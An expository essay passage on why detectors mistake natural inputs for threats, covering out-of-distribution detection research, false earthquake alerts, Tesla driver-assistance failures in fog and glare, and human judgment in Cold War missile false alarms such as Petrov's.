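A few labelled foreign examples therefore helped a lot. But they all came from one foreign class, which was also in the test, so the averages don't show how much better the network became at detecting classes absent from its training data.

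Even the 83 per cent is a little too high, because the researchers used a validation set that included foreign examples to decide which stage of training to keep. Although the simulated patterns were clean enough for a non-expert to tell the four classes apart by eye, a detector trained only on normal examples still put about one pair in six in the wrong order.

### High likelihoods for foreign images

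*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that generative models can fail completely as anomaly detectors. They had seemed a principled choice, because a model that has learned which inputs are probable should give strange ones a low probability. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It assigned a higher probability to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

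They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Photographs of animals and vehicles, the kind the model was trained on, averaged 3.464, and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and the model's typical density for a house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Other types of generative model also gave house numbers higher likelihoods. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles.

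Part of the explanation is that house-number images vary less, so they fall near the middle of the range that the photographs cover. In many dimensions, the middle can be the most likely point even though almost no real examples lie near it. If 3,072 numbers each follow a standard bell curve, the single most likely combination is all zeros, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A likelihood detector on a noisy radar could similarly rate the steady zeros from a dead receiver as more normal than any real recording.

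Later methods dealt with the original example. One divides the likelihood by that of a second model, which captures mostly background texture. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists this method's AUROC on the same pair of collections as 93 per cent. But the correction was fragile. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), one version's AUROC fell from 91 per cent on house numbers at normal brightness to 30 per cent when the images were dimmed to a fifth of that brightness.

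### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm trained only on normal data can approach the best possible detector as its training data grow. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every possible combination of normal and foreign data.

One obstacle is overlap. Let α be the share of foreign inputs in use, which the training data can't reveal. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires

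lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal inputs + α × lowest error on foreign inputs

The right-hand side is zero because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on foreign inputs. If some normal and foreign inputs look the same, every detector gets some of them wrong, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails.

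Suppose a certain echo is equally common among birds and drones, and a detector's training data contain only birds. The detector should accept the echo if one object in a thousand is a drone, but flag it if 999 in a thousand are. It can't learn which case applies from recordings of birds, however many it has.

The proofs also show that learning can fail even when normal and foreign inputs never overlap. Foreign inputs might lie in the gaps between normal examples, however many the detector has. The results are better for far inputs, such as images that differ from the training data in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version, reaches similar conclusions when AUROC is the measure of success, and advises against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

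Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that these results are too pessimistic about realistic data. If foreign inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from normal ones, a detector can accept an input within τ of a training example and flag any other. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as the training examples cover more of the normal region.

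However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. If normal data spread over ten times τ on each feature, covering them takes roughly 1,000 examples for three features and 10 billion for ten. The rule would have worked at Thule if speed had been one of a few features, because the moon is much slower than a missile. With range alone, the readings for the moon and the missiles overlap, and the guarantee no longer holds.

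### The wrong question

Fang and colleagues ask whether detection is possible at all. Li and colleagues argue more specifically that most methods use a classifier that never learned the features needed for detection. A classifier trained to separate cats from trucks need not learn what separates cats from dogs. When Li's team trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 54 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

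A missile warning network could easily have the same problem. It can separate missiles from aircraft by height alone, so it may never compute how long an object stays in view. In that case, no anomaly score based on the network's features would flag the moon for moving slowly.

Another problem with the maximum softmax and energy scores is that they measure uncertainty about which class is right. A classifier may give similar probabilities to "dog" and "ball" for a normal photograph that contains both, yet it often gives foreign images high-confidence labels. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that such scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60 per cent.

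A simple "oracle" classifier trained on the features of both normal and foreign images gives a rough upper limit on how well any method could do, since a real detector never has the foreign images to train on. Even with the largest model tested, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect in a difficult case where the foreign images resembled the normal ones. The usual methods did considerably worse than the oracle, mainly because they give weight to features that don't help. Dropping those features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the right ones to drop depend on the foreign images, and a choice that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

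The popular remedies also have drawbacks. Training a network to be unsure about a set of foreign images helped it detect most other foreign images, but it also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10 per cent on normal classes under changed conditions, such as noise. For a warning radar, the equivalent would be getting worse at recognising a real missile in bad weather.

### Replies, and the results of 2026

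Defenders of these methods can accept much of this. Garov and Chaudhuri say that detectors work reasonably well in practice, perhaps because real data are easier than the worst cases in the proofs. The indoor radar study supports them. Mahalanobis distance separated seated people from household objects almost perfectly there, even though it uses a classifier trained only on normal data.

Flawed tests also explain some poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 33 per cent on a collection of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test had treated memos as foreign, although the detector's training data included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 91 per cent.

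But the corrected tests support Li and colleagues on the main point. Across 19 settings, a classifier given labels separated normal from foreign inputs with an AUROC of 87 to 100 per cent, and no detector without labels matched it. In one near case, posts about Apple hardware in a collection of newsgroup messages, the detectors without labels scored only 51 to 60 per cent. The inputs contained the information needed to separate them, but without foreign examples the detectors couldn't identify which part of it mattered.

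Another reply is that engineers should match the detection method to the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detection methods on 56 image models and found that the particular pairing of model and method accounted for over 20 per cent of the variation in performance. More accurate classifiers did not reliably make better detectors. But engineers need foreign examples to test the pairings on, and a pairing that works for satellites and meteors might not work for the moon.

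The best current results are strong on favourable tasks. *AP-OOD* reports an average AUROC of 96 per cent and an FPR@95 of 16 per cent for models that summarise text, without any foreign examples in training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) covers eight image collections that each contain a single kind of picture. With the threshold again set to accept 95 per cent of normal images, a Mahalanobis detector using features from a separate "teacher" network accepted only 1.1 per cent of images from other domains. But it accepted 81 per cent of images from new classes in the same domain. The other methods also had high error rates on these images, and the paper calls this near case "largely unsolved".

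Warning sensors mostly face the near case. Everything a radar records comes through the same antenna and receiver, so a moon echo has the same style as a missile echo, just as a new class of image shares the style of its collection. These benchmarks score single images, but a radar can also use its next few sweeps, which would show how slowly the moon was moving.

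## Natural inputs that mislead automated systems in use today

Natural signals also mislead some civilian systems in daily use. Records of these errors are patchier than in benchmarks, where researchers can count every error because every input is labelled. Earthquake alerts have the most complete figures.

### Thunder in a network of phones

Since 2021 Google has used Android phones to detect earthquakes. Each phone contains an accelerometer, a small motion sensor included mainly to rotate the display when the user turns the phone. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network works. A phone takes part only while it is plugged in and lying still. If its software detects a sudden change in acceleration, it sends the readings and a rough location to Google's servers. The servers search for an earthquake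 that would explain which phones responded and when, and declare one if the fit is good enough.

If the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, the system sends two kinds of alert. People expected to feel weak shaking get an ordinary notification called "Be Aware". People expected to feel moderate or stronger shaking get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and makes a sound even if the phone is silenced.

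Google's researchers describe the detector as largely hand-built. They have tuned it on past earthquakes, but it mainly checks whether the readings fit the known physics of seismic waves.

Thunder can also shake many phones over a wide area. In an interview in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026), Mousavi says the team separates storms from earthquakes by how the waves spread and which phones they trigger. Strong seismic waves travel at 3 to 3.5 km a second and cross 20 km in about six seconds, while thunder takes about a minute. This difference should make the two easy to tell apart, unless thunder from different parts of a lightning channel, which can be many kilometres long, reaches widely separated phones at almost the same moment. The shaking then appears to spread much faster than sound, which is one way the system could mistake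 a storm for an earthquake.

Google issued earthquake alerts for 1,279 events, and only three, or about one in 430, were false, according to *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, a news story from Science reprinted by the Argentine university UNDEF. The story lists thunderstorms as one cause but doesn't specify how many of the three false alerts they caused. With so few false alerts, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 150 to one in 2,000.

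The total of 1,279 is also uncertain. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the news story, gives an average of about 60 alerted events a month over three years, or roughly 2,160. The lower figure may cover a shorter period or leave out some alerts. Either way, about one false alert a year is very few for a network in 98 countries, given that the DEW Line's designers were willing to accept one a day from each radar.

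More false alerts have occurred since. On 14 February 2025, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for earthquakes at sea, 55 km from the Brazilian town of Ubatuba. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that seismic networks recorded nothing there. The cause is unclear, so these alerts can't be counted among the thunderstorm cases.

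A false alert from thunder is best described as a rare condition. Storms are common and the engineers had planned for them, but few produce a pattern that fits an earthquake.

### When the alert changes the input

The phone network's worst known error was a missed warning for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey on 6 February 2023. It estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9 and sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, according to The Decoder. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000.

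Google then lengthened the first stage of its assessment and excluded phones with too much background shaking. It also stopped alerts from making phones vibrate, because the vibration interfered with the detection of aftershocks.

People's reactions can have a similar effect. In April 2025 the system detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, and sent alerts to millions of phones. An aftershock followed about two minutes later, and the system estimated its magnitude at 4.1, too low for an alert. Other agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people handling their phones after the first alert may have contributed to the low estimate, along with lingering vibrations from the main earthquake. If so, the alert caused a covariate shift, because phones that had been lying still were now being handled.

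Google's team ran the improved software on the 2023 recordings and found that it would have sent "Take Action" alerts to about 10 million phones. The result is encouraging, but the team had designed the changes after studying that earthquake, so the Marmara earthquake was a fairer test. In that earthquake, the strong alerts still covered too small an area.

### The Nevada earthquake that didn't happen

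ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system for the west coast, uses dedicated seismometers instead of phones. On 4 December 2025 it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when there had been no earthquake. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts to drop, cover and hold on, according to a Reuters story in Aletihad.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary analysis, traces the alert, which had no natural cause, to readings from five seismometers. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres produced three of the false readings, and a broken seismometer produced a fourth. The fifth station, in a town, had picked up local noise.

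FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 km apart, before it sends an alert. This rule is very effective if the sensors fail independently. If each of four stations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment, the chance of all four giving false readings together is one in a trillion. But if a single fault, also with a one-in-a-thousand chance, can corrupt three stations at once, only the fourth needs a separate false reading, and the chance rises to one in a million. Turner's hypothetical missile-warning system had the same weakness when its false detections came in groups of three.

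The rule is hand-built, and degraded equipment was the main cause of the failure. According to a news article posted by the office of Rep. Kevin Mullin of California, ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations of its own in California, Oregon and Washington, but it also takes data from neighbouring states. So a fault on a link from Nevada could trigger a false warning in California.

A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that he knew of no earlier false alert like it, although the system had overestimated the size or depth of real earthquakes. The USGS analysis doesn't include the number of correct alerts ShakeAlert has issued, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. The agency is changing how the software recognises false triggers. Requiring more stations would be easier, but it would delay alerts. The fastest seismic waves take about three seconds to travel another 20 km, and people close to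 the earthquake may have only a few seconds of warning to begin with.

### Cars in glare and fog

The moon also caused a false detection by a Tesla's driver-assistance software. In July 2021, the car's owner posted a video of its display, which kept showing the low, yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. He said the car kept trying to slow down.

The mistake is understandable in a single picture, because the moon is about half a degree across, the same as a 30 cm traffic light seen from 33 metres. But a car at 100 km an hour would pass a real light at that distance in just over a second, whereas the moon stays ahead for as long as the road points towards it. As at Thule, the moon was near to what the system was built to detect at any one moment, but far from it over time. Tesla's detector was trained on pictures that presumably included the moon, though perhaps few in which it looked so much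 like a traffic light.

More often, sunlight and weather cause trouble by hiding things. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began to investigate crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the results of the first stage. FSD relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the previous section's terms, this software is an anomaly detector that abstains, leaving the driver to take over.

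NHTSA identified nine incidents involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, including one fatal crash. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In several crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that the regulator was examining six more possibly related crashes.

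These conditions were neither unseen nor rare, so the failure is one of a degraded sensor, together with a monitor that didn't recognise the degradation in time. The physics of fog explains why the timing is difficult. In even fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀e^(−kd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and k measures how thick the fog is. If the fog leaves 5 per cent of the contrast at 100 metres, it leaves about 22 per cent at 50 metres. A car travelling at 108 km an hour covers those last 50 metres in 1.7 seconds. A monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, because if it waits until a vehicle emerges, it will warn the driver too late.

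In thick enough fog, an empty road and a road with a stationary car on it can produce almost the same picture. More training can't teach a system to tell them apart, for the same reason that it can't teach one to distinguish birds from drones with identical echoes. Glare can also hide a car by pushing part of the camera's sensor to its maximum reading, which erases whatever was in that part of the scene. A radar would still receive an echo through fog or against the sun, though NHTSA's summary contains no finding on whether radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

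Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, Tesla also said publicly that its "direct photon counting" technique removes the problem of glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

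The regulator then opened an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the usual step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and focuses on whether the system warns drivers early enough to respond, according to NHTSA (2026). On 2 July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still open then, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

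### Smoke, fog and dust on wildfire cameras

Wildfire agencies in California and elsewhere use cameras on hilltops and towers to look for smoke. Learned classifiers flag images that may show smoke, and people check them. Software for fire-detecting satellites can calculate where the sun's reflection will fall, but no equally simple rule distinguishes fog from smoke in camera images.

Fog, low cloud and dust can be mistaken for smoke because all four can look pale and soft-edged, and all drift. A low sun makes mistakes more likely by lighting up haze that is hardly visible at noon. Smoke is hardest to identify just after a fire starts, when it fills only a few pixels and an early report would help most.

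A sequence of pictures is more useful than a single one for telling smoke from dust or fog. Smoke usually keeps rising from one spot, while the dust behind a tractor has a moving source and fog can fill a whole valley. A second camera can help locate the source. But a patch of mist in a gully can stay in one place and look much like a small fire.

Most of these are everyday conditions, so the main problem is class overlap. A new camera site can add covariate shift if it is foggier than the sites where the training pictures were taken.

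The number of pictures makes even a low error rate expensive. Take a network of 1,000 cameras, each of which supplies one picture a minute. That is 1.44 million pictures a day. If the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it produces 144 false reports. With ten real fires that day, all of them detected, only about one report in fifteen is genuine. (These numbers are invented and don't describe any particular network.)

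One person who spends a minute on each false report can check 144 of them in 2.4 hours. If fog raises the error rate to one in 1,000, checking the false reports takes 24 hours, or three eight-hour shifts. Waiting a minute for a second picture would remove some random errors, but it would help less with errors caused by fog, because a fog bank is usually still there.

Human review also changes what a false-alarm rate means. A network's operators can calculate the rate from everything the software flags, or only from the reports that reviewers pass on to firefighters. The second figure may be very low even if the software is wrong most of the time, because it measures the software and the reviewers together. It also leaves out real fires that reviewers dismiss. If a reviewer mistakes smoke for fog, the record will show a correctly rejected false alarm unless a later report of the fire leads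 someone to correct it.

### What incident reports can't show

NHTSA can't calculate a failure rate from the nine Tesla incidents without knowing how far cars had driven with FSD switched on in glare, fog or dust, and how often the monitor had warned drivers correctly. The number of vehicles is a poor substitute. The first stage of the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles, or one incident for every 268,000. The second stage covered 3.2 million, so the same nine incidents work out at one for every 356,000. The rate appears to improve only because the investigation covered more vehicles.

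The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla also took seven months to report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of delayed crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

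Errors that don't cause a crash are even more likely to go unrecorded. The public knows about the car that mistook the moon for a traffic light because its driver filmed the mistake. Other drivers may have had the same problem and pressed the accelerator without reporting it.

Companies can also choose which figure to put first. For the Marmara earthquake, Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report 99 per cent precision and say that 90 per cent of the people in the shaken area could have received a correct and timely warning. These figures refer to the weaker "Be Aware" alerts and count everyone who lived in the area, with or without an Android phone. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking. Only about 1 per cent of them were in areas that received a "Take Action" alert, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that level of shaking arrived. The paper gives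 both results and acknowledges that focusing on one successful earthquake introduces a selection bias, but its abstract gives only the better figures.

Google's accounts of that earthquake differ even on basic facts. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, puts the first alert 8 seconds after the earthquake began and the number of alerts at over 11 million. The later paper reports that the first alert went out in under 6 seconds and that more than 16 million users received one. The two accounts may use different definitions of the earthquake's start or different ways of counting alerts, but outsiders can't check without the underlying data. Allen Husker, a seismologist quoted by TechSpot, said independent access to the data and algorithms would help build confidence in the system.

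Public incident databases have a different problem, because they collect cases under a very broad heading. The AI Incident Database includes the Nevada alert, with The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) among its reports. The entry is a useful record of the event, but the main causes were a communications fault and a broken seismometer. Anyone estimating how often natural inputs mislead learned classifiers from the number of entries would first have to remove cases like this one, and would still have no count of the times the classifiers were right.

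## What people used to reject the alarms

NORAD's staff in 1960 and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Soviet satellite centre in 1983, rejected the warnings mostly on evidence that the computers either lacked or didn't use. They could not explain the signals at the time, because NORAD's staff did not know that their radar had detected the moon, nor Petrov that sunlight had probably set off his alarm.

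### Khrushchev in New York

Smith gives three reasons for rejecting the 1960 alarm: the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, international tension was not especially high, and the radar system was new. According to Today I Found Out, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked his chief of intelligence where Khrushchev was and called off the alert when he heard the answer. Time describes a television re-creation in which the commander ruled out an attack after the computers showed no launch point and predicted no impacts. Ray's history confirms that there were no impact predictions. The other reasons come from later accounts, so we can't tell how much each mattered on the day.

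The reasons for rejecting the alarm affect different parts of Bayes' rule. Khrushchev's visit and the calm international situation lowered the prior probability of an attack. The system was new, which made a false alarm more likely and the warning weaker evidence of an attack.

In the earlier example, an attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, and an alarm raised that to about 1 per cent. If Khrushchev's visit made an attack ten times less likely, the same alarm would raise the chance to only 0.1 per cent. If the radar was also in its first week and gave a false alarm on one day in ten instead of one in 1,000, an alarm would multiply the odds by about 10 instead of 999. The chance of an attack after the alarm would then be about 1 in 100,000, the same as before the alarm in the original example.

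Khrushchev's visit was evidence against an attack only if NORAD was right about how the Soviet leadership would behave, and an enemy who knew of this reasoning could exploit it. The lack of impact predictions was evidence that didn't depend on anyone's intentions, because any real missile would have an impact point. But the predictions might also have been missing because the computer, which had been in service for four days, had failed to calculate them.

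### Five missiles

Petrov gave similar reasons, according to Podvig's summary of his account. A sudden attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more missiles. False alarms were familiar, and the system was still new. The operators' visual picture also did not confirm a launch. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) gives the number of missiles as the decisive reason.

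A report of five missiles is evidence against an attack to the extent that a real attack would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose one attack in 50 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while nine false alarms in ten would show that few. A report of five then divides the odds of an attack by 45. If the visual picture would have confirmed nine real launches in ten, the lack of confirmation divides the odds by about ten again. The weak point is the one-in-50 figure, which is a guess about American plans. Soviet leaders at the time feared a strike aimed at killing them before they could respond, and such a strike might begin with only a few missiles.

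Petrov also knew the equipment well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's software. According to Chatham House, he was suspicious even of the top reliability reading, because the system should not have been able to reach it in those conditions.

Physics Today adds that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, which was reassuring later but can't have helped Petrov much when he made his decision. Forden and colleagues say that the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so the radars would not have detected the missiles until about 15 minutes after launch. According to a note printed with their article, Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes.

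Petrov later put the odds that the threat was real at 50/50, according to Chatham House. If that was his estimate after weighing all the evidence, his reasons were less conclusive than they sound in retellings, and the choice also depended on which mistake would be worse. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes him as saying he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war.

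### Did Petrov prevent a war?

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the familiar account, in which Petrov resisted protocol and pressure to act quickly. It concludes that his decision may have saved the world from all-out nuclear war.

Podvig's 2025 paper argues that the alarm would probably have been recognised as false anyway. Petrov's centre handled only the satellites. Its reports went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces and finally to the General Staff. Operators also generally knew that the system was unreliable.

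Soviet procedure did not call for an immediate launch either. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for it. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate after that.

Other incidents support this argument. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact, and nobody began the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat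 alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. All but one recognised the order as a mistake.

Few Soviet documents are available, so finding no evidence that the General Staff considered acting is only weak evidence that it didn't. A preliminary command would itself have been dangerous, because it would have allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the leadership was lost and nuclear explosions had been confirmed. Petrov also made the right decision without knowing what the officers above him would do. But the claim that he prevented a war requires all the later safeguards to have failed, and Podvig gives good reasons to doubt that they would have.

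A good outcome can also come from ignorance. Sankaran writes that later in 1983, parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise, and the American general Leonard Perroots decided not to raise his own forces' readiness. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

### The warning at Opana

On 7 December 1941, an Army radar at Opana, at the northern end of Oahu, Hawaii, detected Japanese aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site* puts the first detection at 7:02 a.m. The echo was the largest that the two operators, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, had ever seen. This first wave had 183 aircraft, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. At about 7:15 the operators reported the echo to the information centre at Fort Shafter, and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter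 pilot, told them not to worry about it. The attack began 40 minutes later.

Tyler had a sensible reason for rejecting the alarm. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* explains that a friend had told him a local radio station played Hawaiian music without a break to guide in bombers from the mainland. He had heard uninterrupted music on his drive to work, so he expected a flight of B-17s. *Secrets of Radar* (2015) confirms that he was right about the B-17s, which were in the air and ran into the Japanese attack. It was only Tyler's second shift, nobody had trained him for the work, and several boards of inquiry later cleared him of negligence.

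The accounts disagree about whether the aircraft's direction fitted Tyler's explanation. The museum says they were almost on a direct line from San Francisco, while Lockard recalled telling Tyler they were coming from an unusual direction. The Japanese came from the north and San Francisco lies to the north-east, which favours Lockard's version.

The size of the echo was a better clue. Petrov asked whether five missiles looked like a real attack. To make a similar check, Tyler needed to judge whether the expected bombers, about a dozen, could produce the largest echo the operators had ever seen, but he didn't have the experience to do that.

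An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right in 1960 and 1983 but wrong in 1941. The two successes aren't evidence that people are good at telling false alarms from real attacks, because neither involved an attack.

Context can also make a harmless object look hostile. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defences were tracking an American reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when a Korean airliner strayed off course. According to Chatham House, the radar trackers lost the reconnaissance plane and picked up the airliner. A fighter pilot followed it and reported flashing lights, but this did not worry the ground controllers. He shot the airliner down on their orders, killing all 269 people on board.

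### Trust in a reliable system

Podvig writes that the low reliability of Soviet warning systems was one of the things that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions. Fixing the ordinary faults also removes this reason to doubt an alarm.

People should generally trust a warning system more if it gives fewer false alarms. If false alarms fall from ten a year to one every ten years, and detection stays as good, each alarm becomes 100 times stronger as evidence of an attack. But the lower rate was measured under familiar conditions. An unforeseen moonrise could set off the better system as easily as the worse one, and the better system's crew would have less reason to question the alarm and less practice in doing so.

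In June 1980, American officers gave too much weight to a faulty display even though the sensors were working. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), also by Podvig, traces the error to a computer chip that inserted random 2s into messages from NORAD. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller soon ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

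By one account, NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, officers called a higher-level conference at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific two minutes later. The alert ended at 2:58. Podvig suggests that an option on the officers' checklist for not trusting the display might have helped.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that it can be measured by counting how often people give up a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes this more common, which makes them hard to apply to missile warning.

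*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the experiment closest to the problem of earned trust, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

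Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then usually received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer.

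In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences in background, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, so greater familiarity with AI could explain part of the difference.

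The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the adviser described this way was no more accurate. A good test record is usually a sound reason for trust, but here the description made people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. They put it at about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. That is probably too high, because the analysis seems to count people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 trials with algorithmic advice. The analysis includes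 1,592, so few or none seem to have been excluded.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel were often too reluctant to follow the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this reluctance.

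Automation bias depends on the task and the participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, with weaker effects among experts doing work like their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. None of these experiments reproduces the situation of an officer who sees one strange error from a system that has been reliable for years.

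### When the system abstains

Researchers often assume that when a system abstains, the person who takes over will decide as well as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems.

Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For one group, the AI showed all its predictions. For the other, it withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or would have abstained:

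| | Correct decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns give the share of patients who got a treatment they didn't need and the share who didn't get one they needed. Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments but didn't reduce the missed ones. The clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

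A warning officer could make the same mistake and read "unable to classify" as "probably harmless". A more useful message would give the reason for abstaining, for example that an echo is at a missile's range but is hardly moving. The officer also needs time and another source of information, or they will have to guess in place of the computer.

### When a second sensor helps

American early warning combines satellites with radars, an approach officially called "dual phenomenology" (Sankaran). It protects well against the natural signals of 1960 and 1983, because the moon doesn't look like rocket exhaust in infrared, and sunlight on a cloud doesn't produce a missile's radar echo. The Soviet Union applied the same principle in 1984 when it added a second satellite angle, although both satellites detected infrared.

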